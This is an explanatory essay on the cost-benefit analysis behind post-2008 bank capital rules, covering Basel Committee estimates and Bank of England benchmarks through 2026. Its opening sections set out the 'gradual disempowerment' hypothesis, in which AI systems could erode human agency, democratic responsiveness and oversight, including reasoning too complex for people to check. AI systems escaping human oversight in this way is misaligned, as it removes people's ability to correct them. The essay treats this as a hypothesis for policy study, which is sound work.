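# Cost-benefit analysis of bank capital rules and the problem of unpriced harms from human disempowerment by AI

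## What are bank capital rules, cost-benefit analysis and disempowerment?

Bank capital rules set the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from investors who have agreed to bear its losses, chiefly shareholders. Regulators raised these minimums after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They justified the increase with cost-benefit analysis, which compares all of a rule's effects in one unit, usually money or economic output, to see whether the gains exceed the losses. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now warn of disempowerment, a harm with no agreed price in which people lose the ability to influence the decisions and institutions that shape their lives.

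### How bank capital works

A bank might have assets of 100, mostly loans. It funded 92 of that by borrowing, largely from depositors. The other 8 is equity, which is the money shareholders paid in plus past profits the bank kept. Because equity is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, any fall in the value of the loans reduces equity first.

| | Assets | Debts | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
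| At the start | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| After a loss of 5 | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| After a loss of 10 | 90 | 92 | −2 |

When borrowers default on loans worth 5, shareholders lose more than half of their stake of 8, but the bank still owns more than it owes. A loss of 10 exceeds their stake and makes the bank insolvent. The missing 2 has to come from depositors, other lenders, or from the public through deposit insurance or a rescue.

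Bankers and politicians often say that banks "hold" or "set aside" capital. Farag, Harland and Nixon warn against this usage in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer, because capital is a source of funds, on the same side of the balance sheet as deposits. The bank in the example has lent out its shareholders' 8 along with the rest of its funds.

Regulators state the requirement as a capital ratio, which is the bank's loss-absorbing funds, mainly equity, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. To find its risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each asset by a weight that the rules set according to risk, then adds up the results. *Bank Capital Requirements* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists US weights of 0% for government bonds, 50% for most ordinary mortgages and 100% for most lending to companies. If the example bank has 20 in government bonds, 40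 in mortgages and 40 in company loans, its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = 60, and its capital ratio is 8 ÷ 60, or about 13%. The international minimum is 8%, though most banks must also hold additional buffers.

The ratio gives regulators a reason to step in well before insolvency. Suppose the loss of 5 falls on the company loans. The bank can still repay every depositor, but its equity drops to 3 and its risk-weighted assets to 55, so the ratio falls to about 5.5%. Under the US rules, a bank below 6% on this measure is "significantly undercapitalized". It cannot pay dividends, it has to give its regulator a plan for rebuilding its capital, and the regulator can press it to sell new shares.

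Risk weights can be wrong. Before 2008, banks bought highly rated mortgage-backed securities, partly because they earned more than other assets with the same weight. Banks lost far more on them than expected. Regulators therefore also apply a simpler test, the leverage ratio, which divides capital by assets without weighting them for risk.

Left to themselves, banks choose to borrow much more than other companies do. One reason is that borrowing raises shareholders' returns when a bank's assets earn more than its debt costs. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 that earn 5 a year, and pays 4% interest on its debt. With 92 of debt and 8 of equity, it pays 3.68 in interest and keeps 1.32, a 16.5% return for shareholders. With 84 of debt and 16 of equity, the return is about 10%. Borrowing magnifies losses in the same way, so lenders would ordinarily charge a thinly capitalised bank more because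 it is closer to insolvency, and its shareholders would bear that cost. But insured depositors have little reason to watch the bank, and other lenders may expect the government to rescue it. Farag and colleagues describe the result as moral hazard, in which banks take more risk, with less capital, than they would if their funders expected to bear the losses.

Economists have long disagreed about whether more equity is costly for society or only for banks. In its pure form, a theorem by the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller implies that the mix of debt and equity does not affect a bank's total funding cost, because shareholders and lenders both face less risk as equity rises and accept lower returns. Passmore, in a 2020 Federal Reserve staff paper, contrasts economists who conclude that regulators could require much more capital at little cost with others who see high borrowing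 as integral to what banks do. The Stanford economist Anat Admati (2024), who is firmly in the first group, argued in a letter to US regulators that banks favour debt because it shifts risks and costs to others and attracts subsidies, including tax breaks. Losing a subsidy makes a bank worse off but does not harm the taxpayers who were funding the subsidy.

British regulators take a middle position. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the committee responsible for financial stability accepts that extra equity makes a bank safer and so lowers the return investors demand, but says this offsets only part of the cost. It therefore expects higher requirements to make loans somewhat more expensive, which reduces investment and eventually output. It weighs this loss against the output that a country saves by having fewer and milder banking crises. Both effects are measured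 in national output, so the committee can subtract one from the other.

### How cost-benefit analysis works

Governments make such comparisons well beyond banking. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) recounts that since 1993, US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations.

Suppose a town is considering a flood wall that would cost £1 million today and prevent £1.5 million of damage, all of it ten years from now. People generally value a pound today more than a pound in ten years, so comparing the two sums requires discounting, which shrinks future amounts by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. The result is called the present value. The *Green Book supplementary guidance* from HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, sets the rate for short-term proposals at 3.5% a year after inflation, as of February 2026. At that rate, the avoided damage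 has a present value of about £1,063,000, which is £63,000 more than the wall costs. At 5%, the present value of the same damage would be only about £921,000, which is less than the wall costs.

Suppose the wall would also close a riverside path that 500 people enjoy. The path has no market price, so the town has to find its value some other way. It could ask people for their willingness to pay, the most each would give up to keep the path, or their willingness to accept, the least each would take as compensation for losing it. If willingness to pay averages £100, the path is worth £50,000 and the wall still passes, with £13,000 to spare. If willingness to accept averages £300, the path is worth £150,000 and the wall fails by £87,000.

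The two answers can differ without anyone being confused, because what a person can pay is limited by what they have, while the compensation they might demand has no such limit. Choosing between the questions also involves judging who has the better claim to start with. The town treats people as customers if it asks them to pay for the path, and as owners if it offers them compensation.

An analyst who puts a monetary value on losing the path has monetised that effect. If the analyst can only describe it ("500 people lose a pleasant walk"), the effect is unmonetised and appears in the assessment as text beside the figures.

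### What disempowerment means

Disempowerment covers losses of agency, democratic responsiveness and oversight, which can happen separately. Agency is a person's ability to make and act on their own decisions. Democratic responsiveness is how closely a government's actions follow what its citizens want. Oversight is people's ability to understand, check, correct or stop a system that acts for them.

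*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes hypothetical ways AI could erode each of these. In its scenario for agency, AI systems draft and interpret so much of the law that citizens cannot understand it without AI help. To add an everyday illustration, a tenant contesting an eviction would have to accept whatever argument the software produced, unable to judge whether it was good. The tenant might even win more often than before, but would no longer have a part in the decision.

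AI could make democratic governments less responsive to their citizens by changing where tax revenue comes from. A government that gets most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies no longer depends on a skilled and productive population to fund itself. Elections continue, but ministers lose less by ignoring parents who demand better schools, because government revenue depends less on what their children will earn.

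Oversight could weaken inside the same government if, for example, a benefits office handed its decisions to an AI system. Legislators can summon an official and ask why a family lost its payments, but the AI system's reasoning may be too complex for any person to review. A board with the formal power to correct the system might have to rely on a second AI system to find out what the first one did.

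Each of these losses can occur without the others, which matters for valuation. An AI system that reliably gave voters what they wanted would preserve democratic responsiveness even if nobody could check it or switch it off. People could also keep full control of their private affairs under a government that had stopped responding to them. A price for one of the three losses, if anyone found one, would not automatically apply to the others.

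### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues argued in January 2025 that people could lose their influence to AI without a sudden event, through many separate decisions that each looked sensible at the time. Most warnings about losing control to AI do involve a sudden event, such as a powerful system turning against its makers.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because people influence them in two ways. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the institutions need human work and cooperation to function. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because their labour is useful. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of national output, and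 payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues credit this dependence on people with much of the historical growth of public education and political rights.

AI could remove institutions' need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI systems become able to do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, then employers, armies and ministries will have less use for people at every level. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that keeps humans in charge of its decisions loses business to a faster rival that does not, and states face similar pressure from other states.

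Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution would rescue a failing one, and they give redistribution as an example. If people can no longer earn a living, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their livelihood when it no longer depended on them for revenue, which would shift power from citizens to the state.

In the milder version, people stay comfortable and total output may keep growing, but people have less influence over events. In the extreme version, they can no longer secure basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, because people would have lost the means they need to recover it.

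This is a hypothesis, and it depends on several assumptions that might not hold. AI would have to replace people across almost the whole economy, and people would have to fail to coordinate against the change even after noticing it. The most contestable assumption is that institutions behave well largely because they need people. Laws, habits and elections might keep them behaving well long after they stop needing people. The best evidence for the assumption comes from "rentier states", countries whose governments live mainly on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. But these countries differ from rich democracies in many ways besides their source of revenue, so they can't show how much less accountable an established democracy would become. Kulveit and colleagues note that the world has never seen these institutions run without human participation, which may explain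 why people overlook the danger and also means that nobody has been able to observe how large it is.

Bank regulators were in a better position because banking crises had happened many times and economists could estimate how much output each one had cost. When the Basel Committee, the international body that drafts bank capital standards, assessed higher requirements in 2010, it could compare the harm from crises with the cost of preventing them in the same unit. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking disempowerment with measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular culture that humans create and the complexity of legislation. There is no obvious way to add these measures together, let alone subtract the cost of a regulation from them. If the harm from disempowerment has no common unit, how much of the bank regulators' method can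 governments still use, and on what basis should they decide the rest?

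## How did regulators justify higher bank capital after 2008?

In December 2009, international regulators proposed that banks should fund themselves with more capital and keep more assets that they could quickly turn into cash. They published their economic case the following August. The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) compares two versions of the same economy, one where banks have fully adjusted to tougher rules and one where the rules never changed. The yearly difference in output between them is the net benefit:

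net benefit = (fall in the annual probability of a crisis × output lost per crisis) − output lost each year to dearer credit

Suppose tougher capital rules cut the annual chance of a crisis from 5% to 4%, and a crisis costs 60% of one year's national output (GDP) in total. The benefit is 1% of 60%, or 0.6% of GDP a year. If more expensive credit costs 0.1% of GDP a year, the net benefit is 0.5% of GDP a year.

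The Basel Committee compares one year's cost of higher capital with all the damage from a crisis, which could last for decades. It explains this with the example of a museum's security system. The museum pays guards every year to lower the chance of a theft that year. A theft may mean losing a painting forever, so the calculation includes the whole loss.

### How often crises happen and what they cost

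The Basel Committee estimated how often banking crises occur from two lists that economists had already compiled. For the Committee's member countries from 1985 to 2009, one list had 34 crises and the other had 24, because the compilers disagreed about what counts as a crisis. Only the longer list includes Australia in 1989, Italy in 1990, and Britain in 1991 and 1995. The two counts give average frequencies of 5.2% and 3.6% a year per country. The Committee settled on about 4.5%, or one crisis per country every 22 years, and treated this as the probability of a crisis in any given year. The figure depends on the period, since there were no banking crises between the Second World War and the 1970s, when governments controlled banks very tightly.

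The cost of a crisis was harder to agree on. GDP typically falls by about 10% from peak to trough, but that figure doesn't reflect how long GDP stays down. The Committee instead used the cumulative loss, which is the sum of each year's gap between actual GDP and the path it was following before the crisis. If GDP is 8% below that path in the first year, then 6%, 4% and 2%, and then catches up, the cumulative loss is 20% of a year's GDP before discounting.

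Some economies return to their old growth rate after a crisis but from a lower level, so their GDP stays below its earlier path indefinitely. The Committee discounted these losses at 5% a year, which makes a permanent loss of 1% of GDP equivalent to losing 21% of one year's GDP today. A permanent fall of 7.5% is therefore equivalent to losing about 158% of one year's GDP.

The Committee found 13 usable estimates of the cumulative loss. Four were based on the assumption that the damage eventually ends, and these ranged from 16% to 21% of a year's GDP, with a median of 19%. The other nine allowed for permanent damage and ranged from 42% to 302%, with a median of 158%. The Committee used the median of all 13, which was 63%, as its main case. It gave less weight to 158% because the longer a loss lasts, the more likely it is that something else caused it, such as a slowdown in productivity that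 would have happened anyway.

The 63% figure is a compromise between two answers to the factual question of whether economies recover from banking crises. It also depends on how many researchers happened to study each possibility. Two more estimates from researchers who assumed a full recovery would have lowered the median to 42%.

Only one of the 13 estimates covered the crisis that had prompted the reforms. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, assessed the cost of that crisis in a 2010 speech, *The $100 Billion Question*. The narrowest measure was the US government's expected loss on its bank rescues, about $100 billion, or less than 1% of US GDP. But world output in 2009 was about 6.5% lower than it would have been without the crisis, a loss of roughly $4 trillion in one year. If a quarter of that loss proved permanent, the total would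 come to 90% of a year's world GDP. It would be 170% if half the loss proved permanent and 350% if all of it did.

These totals depend heavily on how future losses are valued. Haldane used the same 5% discount rate as the Basel Committee, but assumed that the yearly loss would grow with the economy at 3% a year, and admitted to choosing both rates "somewhat arbitrarily". The Committee's conversion leaves out growth, so under it a permanent loss of 6.5% would be worth about 137% of a year's GDP, compared with Haldane's 350%. Haldane also accepted that banks were not to blame for the whole loss, since reckless lending also requires willing borrowers.

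### How capital changes the odds of a crisis

To use these loss estimates, the Basel Committee had to estimate how much the chance of a crisis falls when banks hold more capital, which it described as particularly difficult. It defined capital narrowly, as ordinary shareholders' equity minus assets such as goodwill that may be worthless if a bank fails. By this definition, the average capital ratio before the reforms was about 7%. This figure is not comparable with the official minimum of 8%, which counted a wider range of funds.

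One approach was to look for patterns in past crises. Researchers in Britain and Japan built three statistical models from the records of 13 or 14 rich countries since 1980. For each country and year, they recorded whether a crisis occurred and the conditions beforehand: how much capital and how many liquid assets banks had, how fast house prices were rising, and whether the country was borrowing from abroad. They then estimated how much less likely a crisis was when banks had more capital, all else equal. Because crises also deplete capital, they used capital levels from earlier years to avoid mistaking that effect for a cause. Even so, past patterns might not hold once regulators require every bank to hold more capital.

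The other approach treated the banking system as an investment portfolio. The chance that several companies in a bond portfolio will default together depends on how much the value of each company's assets swings, how much equity each has to absorb losses, and whether the companies tend to get into trouble at the same time. Researchers applied this method to banks, then recalculated the odds of a crisis with more equity. In a Bank of England model of the five largest British banks, a crisis meant that at least two failed. In two other models, covering 51 large banks around the world, it meant that at least four did. This approach relies less on the small number of past crises, but in two of the three models the riskiness of banks' assets stays fixed. If banks responded to higher requirements by making riskier loans, the extra capital would protect them less than those two models imply.

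At a capital ratio of 7%, the annual chance of a crisis averages 4.6% across all six models, close to the historical frequency. It falls to 3.0% at a ratio of 8%, 1.9% at 9% and 1.4% at 10%. The chance falls in every model, but the size of the drop varies. Going from 7% to 8% cuts it by 0.6 percentage points in one of the Japanese models and by 3.4 in the Bank of England's.

In every model, each extra percentage point of capital eventually brings less benefit than the one before. Raising a bank's equity from 7 to 8 percent saves it only if its losses fall between those two levels. Very large losses are rarer than large ones, so going from 12 to 13 percent saves the bank far less often.

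### What dearer credit costs

The cost estimate starts with what banks pay for their funds. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), a companion report from regulators, gives the example of a bank that pays 5% on its deposits and debt and whose shareholders expect 15%. If the bank replaces 1 of debt with 1 of equity for every 100 of assets, its funding costs rise by 0.10. Loans make up two-thirds of its assets, so to keep its shareholders' return at 15% it has to charge borrowers an extra 0.15 percentage points, or 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

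The Basel Committee made the same kind of calculation for a typical bank in each of 13 countries, using the accounts of more than 6,000 banks from 1993 to 2007. Shareholders had earned an average of 14.8% a year, and the Committee assumed they would keep expecting that return. On that assumption, each extra percentage point on the capital ratio added 13 basis points to loan rates in the median country, so a business with a £200,000 loan would pay £260 more a year.

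More expensive loans discourage investment, which lowers the level of output but not its growth rate. The Committee estimated this loss using 13 models of the whole economy, many of them from central banks. The typical estimate was that each additional percentage point of capital permanently lowers GDP by 0.09%, with individual models ranging from 0.02% to 0.35%.

The reform also included a liquidity rule requiring banks to fund their long-term assets with money that lenders could not withdraw at short notice. The Committee estimated that this would add up to 25 basis points to loan rates, or 14 or less after accounting for banks meeting the rule partly by buying safer assets, which need less capital. On the lower figure, the liquidity rule costs about 0.08% of GDP a year, almost as much as raising the capital ratio by one percentage point.

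### Putting the benefits and costs together

The case for the first extra percentage point of capital was very strong. Raising the ratio from 7% to 8% cuts the annual chance of a crisis by about 1.6 percentage points. If a crisis costs 63% of a year's GDP, that reduction is worth about 1% of GDP a year, while the extra capital costs 0.09%. The Basel Committee published a slightly lower benefit of 0.96%, or 0.87% after subtracting the cost.

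The table gives its results for capital requirements without the liquidity rule. The last three columns show the net benefit for each of the three estimates of what a crisis costs.

| Capital ratio | Annual chance of a crisis | Yearly cost (% of GDP) | Net benefit if a crisis costs 19% | Net benefit if a crisis costs 63% | Net benefit if a crisis costs 158% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.6% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
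| 8% | 3.0% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| 9% | 1.9% | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 3.87 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 4.70 |
| 11% | 1.0% | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.87 | 5.23 |
| 12% | 0.7% | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.94 | 5.54 |
| 13% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.21 | 1.96 | 5.73 |
| 14% | 0.4% | 0.63 | 0.15 | 1.95 | 5.84 |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.90 |

Net benefits are positive at every capital ratio in the table above the 7% starting point, so the Committee could conclude that there was "considerable room" to raise requirements. It did not present any of these ratios as the right level, a question that later economists took up.

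The columns peak at different capital ratios, though, because the benefit of preventing a crisis depends on how much the crisis would cost. Another point of capital costs 0.09% of GDP a year. If a crisis costs 63% of GDP, the extra point is worth it when it cuts the annual chance of a crisis by at least 0.09 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.14 percentage points. Going from 12% to 13% cuts it by 0.2 points, but going from 13% to 14% cuts it by only 0.1, so the net benefit peaks at 13%.

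If the damage is temporary and a crisis costs 19%, an extra point of capital is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of a crisis by at least 0.47 points. The step from 9% to 10% barely meets that threshold, and the next step falls short. If a crisis costs 158%, a cut of 0.06 points is enough, and raising capital is still worthwhile at 15%, where the table ends. The best ratio therefore rises from 10% to at least 15% depending only on whether economies recover from banking crises, which is unresolved.

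The net benefit of the liquidity rule depends on how much capital banks already have. At a capital ratio of 7%, and assuming a crisis costs 63% of GDP, adding the rule brings a net benefit of 0.68% of GDP a year. At 12%, crises are already so unlikely that the rule adds only 0.03% in benefits, less than its cost of 0.08%. Capital and liquidity protect against many of the same crises, so regulators could not value each rule separately and add up the results.

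### Which way the assumptions pushed

Where the evidence was thin, the Basel Committee usually chose the assumption that made its own proposal look worse. It assumed that banks would pass the whole cost of extra capital on to borrowers, though they could absorb the cost of a one-point increase in the capital ratio by cutting operating expenses by 3.5% or by letting the return to shareholders fall by about two percentage points. It also assumed that shareholders and lenders would demand the same return from a safer bank, whereas Modigliani and Miller's theorem predicts that they would accept a lower one. If shareholders accepted a 10% return instead of 14.8%, each one-point increase in the capital ratio would add 7 basis points to loan rates rather than 13.

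These choices greatly affect the cost estimate. The Committee cites the economist Douglas Elliott, who studied a much larger increase, of four percentage points in equity relative to total assets. He estimated that US banks would raise loan rates by about 80 basis points if they passed the full cost on to borrowers, but by only 20 with modest adjustments, such as a return to shareholders of 14% instead of 15%.

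The Committee also left out several likely benefits. Higher bank capital should make crises milder as well as rarer. In the Committee's comparison of ten past crises, countries whose banks had started with less capital tended to lose more output, but the pattern was too weak to rule out chance, so it assumed that capital has no effect on how severe a crisis is. It also did not allow for people's dislike of risk. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout, and a country might similarly pay more than the average cost of a crisis to avoid one. Finally, the Committee did not count the benefit of steadier output in ordinary times. In its models, two extra percentage points of capital reduced the usual swings in GDP by about 2%.

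Other assumptions may have made the benefits look too large. Economies often boom before a banking crisis, and projecting the boom forward overstates the output lost in the crisis. Suppose an economy that can sustain 2.5% annual growth grows at 4% a year for the four years before a crisis. Anyone who treats GDP in the final boom year as normal starts from a level about 6% too high. If losses are counted as permanent, each 1% overstatement of that level adds 21% of a year's GDP to the estimated cost of the crisis.

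A recession can also cause a banking crisis, in which case the crisis did not cause all of the lost output. One team had tested for this by comparing countries in crisis with similar countries that had avoided one, and its estimate of the loss fell only from 16% to 13% of GDP. That estimate covers only temporary losses, so it doesn't show whether permanent losses are real. The best-known study of permanent losses found that GDP ended up 7.5% lower, or 4% lower in the check that gave the smallest loss. At the Committee's discount rate, even a permanent 4% loss is worth 84% of a year's GDP, more than the 63% in the Committee's main case.

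Extra capital might also prevent fewer crises than the models implied. Banks could take more risk in ways supervisors fail to notice, or lending could move to firms outside the rules. The Basel Committee pointed out that this would not necessarily justify lower requirements, because if each percentage point of capital gave less protection, regulators would have to require more capital to get the same protection.

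The first extra percentage point of capital is still justified despite most of these doubts. Its benefit ranges from 0.29% of GDP a year if crises do temporary damage to 2.41% if the damage is large and permanent, compared with a cost of 0.09%. The cost exceeds the benefit only if the smallest loss per crisis is combined with the most pessimistic of the 13 economic models, in which a point of capital costs 0.35%. The case for later points is much less certain. In the main case, going from 12% to 13% adds a benefit of 0.11% at a cost of 0.09%, and a small change to almost any assumption would reverse the result.

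### The cost of getting there

The long-term calculation leaves out the years in which banks are still adjusting. Those years could be worse than the ones that follow, because a bank that needs a higher capital ratio quickly can get it by lending less. A bank with equity of 8 and risk-weighted assets of 100 can reach a ratio of 9% by raising another 1 of equity or by shrinking its risk-weighted assets to about 89. If many banks shrink at once, businesses may be unable to borrow at any interest rate.

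The Macroeconomic Assessment Group, made up of economists from central banks and regulators in 15 countries, estimated the cost of this period using 89 models in which banks raised their capital ratios by one percentage point over four years. In the median result, including the effect of many countries tightening at once, GDP was 0.19% below its expected path after four and a half years and then began to recover. In models where banks restricted credit as well as charging more for it, national GDP fell by 0.32%. The fall was 0.17% if the central bank cut interest rates in response, but in 2010 many central banks had little room left to cut.

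The Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group, had estimated that a two-point increase in capital requirements, together with other reforms, would leave GDP in the United States, the euro area and Japan 3.1% lower after five years. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's equivalent estimate was 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Much of the gap came from different assumptions about what would happen without reform. The institute assumed that banks would go back to borrowing as heavily as they had just before the crisis, so it was comparing the new rules with a credit boom. It also expected shareholders to demand higher returns as governments withdrew their support for banks.

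In December 2010, after regulators had agreed the new requirements, the Macroeconomic Assessment Group published the final version of its report. Large banks' capital ratios averaged 5.7% under a new, stricter definition of capital and would have to rise 1.3 points to reach 7%. The group estimated that if banks had eight years to adjust, each point would lower GDP by at most 0.17%, so the whole increase would lower it by about 0.22%. GDP would reach this low point almost nine years after the start of the adjustment and recover to 0.13% below its expected path by the twelfth year.

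Much of the transition cost is an early part of the long-term cost, so adding the two would count some of it twice. In the final report, each additional percentage point of capital still lowers GDP by 0.10% after twelve years, very close to the permanent 0.09% in the long-term calculation. The Basel Committee's press release, *Assessment of the macroeconomic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010), stated that GDP would return to its previous path after the transition, although GDP was still below that path when the calculations ended in both reports it announced.

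The transition estimates exclude every benefit of extra capital, even though banks become safer as soon as they start to build it up. They also largely leave out the ways banks and borrowers might adapt. Banks could cut expenses or sell assets other than loans, and large companies could borrow by issuing bonds, which would all reduce the cost of the transition. But the cost would be higher if investors were reluctant to buy so many new bank shares at once.

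Both reports give results for a typical economy, which may differ from the economies of the people who bear the costs. *Macroeconomic effects of Basel III* (Cornford 2010), a review for a group of developing countries, points out that the estimates do not distinguish between countries or between parts of the economy. The data came mainly from rich countries. For China, India and Russia, the transition estimates relied entirely on models built by the International Monetary Fund. Even within a rich country, a 0.2% fall in GDP could be much harder on small businesses, which depend on bank loans because they cannot issue bonds.

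## How firm were the estimates, and did they set the rules?

The 2010 calculation made a strong case for more bank capital but did not settle how much more. Economists have since tried to find the capital ratio with the highest net benefit, and their estimates differ widely. For its December 2025 review of capital requirements, the Bank of England gathered 14 studies from the previous ten years that estimated this ratio. The lowest range starts at 9%, in a study of the Basel Committee's member countries. The highest, for Sweden, runs from 25% to 60%.

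These ratios count only common equity, which is ordinary shareholders' equity. Many British figures use a broader measure, Tier 1 capital, which adds certain bonds whose holders take losses before depositors do. The international minimums for the two measures differ by 1.5 percentage points, so the Bank subtracted that amount from any estimate that used Tier 1.

### Why the estimates differ

The Bank grouped the studies by the factors behind their results, and put some in several groups. The last column of the table gives the median for each group, using the midpoint of each study's range.

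| What the studies have in common | Number of studies | Best ratio | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises do limited economic damage | 8 | 9.4–31% | 14% |
| Other reforms since 2008 also reduce the danger | 4 | 9–24.5% | 14% |
| Capital is expensive for the economy | 5 | 9–60% | 23.5% |
| Crises do great economic damage | 7 | 9–60% | 22% |

The studies that found capital expensive have the highest median for the best ratio, even though expensive capital should lower that ratio by making each extra point cost more. All five also found crises very damaging, which seems to have outweighed the higher cost.

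In the Basel Committee's 2010 figures, halving the cost of capital in the main case raises the best capital ratio from 13% to at least 15%, where the figures end, and doubling it lowers the best ratio to 12%. Whether the damage from a crisis is permanent matters more, since that alone moves the best ratio from 10% to 15% or more. The newer research in the Bank's review tends to support lasting damage, and some studies still find lower GDP decades after a crisis.

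Other reforms would lower the best capital ratio. If a better system for dealing with failed banks halved the cost of a crisis, the best ratio on the 2010 figures would fall from 13% to 12%. If the reforms also halved the chance of a crisis at every level of capital, it would fall to 9%, because capital would have much less harm left to prevent.

The estimates also depend on method. Five of the 14 studies used models that simulate a whole economy of households, companies and banks, and their estimates range only from 9.4% to 16%. The Bank points out that such models often understate the frequency of extreme shocks and work best when the economy is close to normal, which makes them less suited to studying crises. The other nine studies rely more directly on past data. Several of those follow the same approach as the Bank's own 2015 analysis, so any agreement with the Bank is not fully independent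 confirmation.

### How the Bank of England chose its number

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee first set a capital benchmark for the major UK banks in 2015. Its staff estimated that the net benefit was highest with Tier 1 capital between 10% and 14% of risk-weighted assets, provided the risk weights were accurate. The committee chose 11%, then added about 2.5 points for risks that the weights miss, such as losses on long-term bonds when interest rates rise. The countercyclical capital buffer, which the Bank can raise in a boom and release in a downturn so that banks keep lending, added another half point and brought the total to 14%.

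The benchmark would have been much higher if the committee had not allowed for resolution, a procedure Britain created after 2008 for failing banks. Under this procedure, the authorities can turn some of a failing bank's debt into equity, so that investors pay to rebuild the bank and its customers can keep using it. The committee judged that resolution, once fully working, would make crises rarer and cheaper, and that banks therefore needed about 5 percentage points less capital, or £95 billion at the time. This adjustment is larger than the 4-point width of the 10–14% range.

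In 2015 this was a forecast. The Bank of England has since examined the major banks' preparations twice, in 2022 and 2024, and concluded that any of them could go through resolution safely. It also used its powers successfully in 2023 on the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank, but that bank was much smaller, and no major UK bank has failed since the procedure was introduced. Some respondents to the Bank's review warned against relying heavily on resolution, because authorities abroad had recently stepped in outside their formal procedures. Switzerland did so in 2023, when it arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse with state support.

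In 2019 the committee kept the 14% benchmark but doubled the normal level of the countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2%. Regulators then lowered other requirements to compensate. The committee estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007, yet many of its warning indicators had not looked worrying until 2004 or later. Starting from 2% would give it more time to react.

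In December 2025 the committee cut the benchmark to 13%.

| Part of the Tier 1 benchmark | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ratio if risk weights were accurate | 11% | 11% |
| Countercyclical buffer | about 0.5% | included in the 11% |
| Risks that the weights miss | about 2.5% | about 2% |
| Benchmark | about 14% | about 13% |

The central estimate of the best ratio did not change. Half of the cut came from counting the countercyclical buffer as part of the 11% instead of adding it on top. The other half came from new international rules, due in January 2027, that should make risk weights more accurate and cover more risks.

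The Bank also pointed out that some banks had become less important to the financial system, and that average risk weights had fallen by 7.5 percentage points since 2016. It estimated that a 14% ratio already required about £60 billion less capital than it would have at 2016 weights.

Much of the newer evidence in the review supports more capital. Equity has become cheaper relative to debt, lenders may reward safer banks more than the Bank assumed in 2015, and governments with large debts have less room to respond to a crisis. The evidence for less capital is that British households and companies owe less than they did and banks lend more carefully. The Bank accepts that 13% is towards the lower end of its own range and of the outside research. Without the allowance for missed risks, its benchmark is equivalent to 9.5% in common equity, and none of the 14 studies gives a range entirely below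 that.

According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025), the finance minister had also asked the committee in November 2024 to find ways for the financial system to contribute more to growth. The committee concluded that financial regulation was not the main reason for Britain's low investment. Its new benchmark largely matched the level that requirements were already due to reach, as new risk weights were going to lower them from about 13.5% to about 13%. UK Finance, which represents the banks, welcomed the lower benchmark but objected that it did not by itself reduce any individual bank's requirements.

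The Bank estimated that current requirements are worth about £15 billion of GDP a year, or more than £500 per household, compared with capital levels before the financial crisis. The estimate uses the 2015 method, in which a crisis costs just under half of a year's GDP even with resolution in place. It is a reason not to return to 2007 capital levels, but it doesn't help to choose between 12%, 13% and 14%. In the Bank's central estimates, losses grow steeply only when capital falls well below the benchmark, and more steeply still if investors stop believing that resolution would work.

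### What followed in 2026

In July 2026 the Bank of England confirmed the 13% benchmark and turned to the leverage ratio, a simpler test that ignores risk weights. It had become the tighter constraint for three of the seven major UK banks. The Bank proposed changes that would lower the leverage ratio required of large banks by about 0.2 percentage points and let regulators release more of the requirement in a crisis. FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements* reported concern within the committee that the changes could add to risks in financial markets. The Bank agreed to study this before consulting.

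The review ended on 26 November 2026 with a proposal for cuts. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) put the total at about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets in normal times. About 0.3 points of this would come from the risk-weighted rules, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026), and the rest from the leverage rules. Large banks that lend mainly within Britain would see their average Tier 1 requirement fall from 13.6% to 13%. The committee also warned that "reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability," according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026).

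The timing was awkward because the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day, warned of a higher risk that several weaknesses in the financial system, including government debt and the increasingly complex borrowing behind AI investment, would cause trouble at once. The Bank can answer that its benchmark is for a normal environment and that it has other tools for dangerous periods. It left one of those tools, the countercyclical buffer, at 2%.

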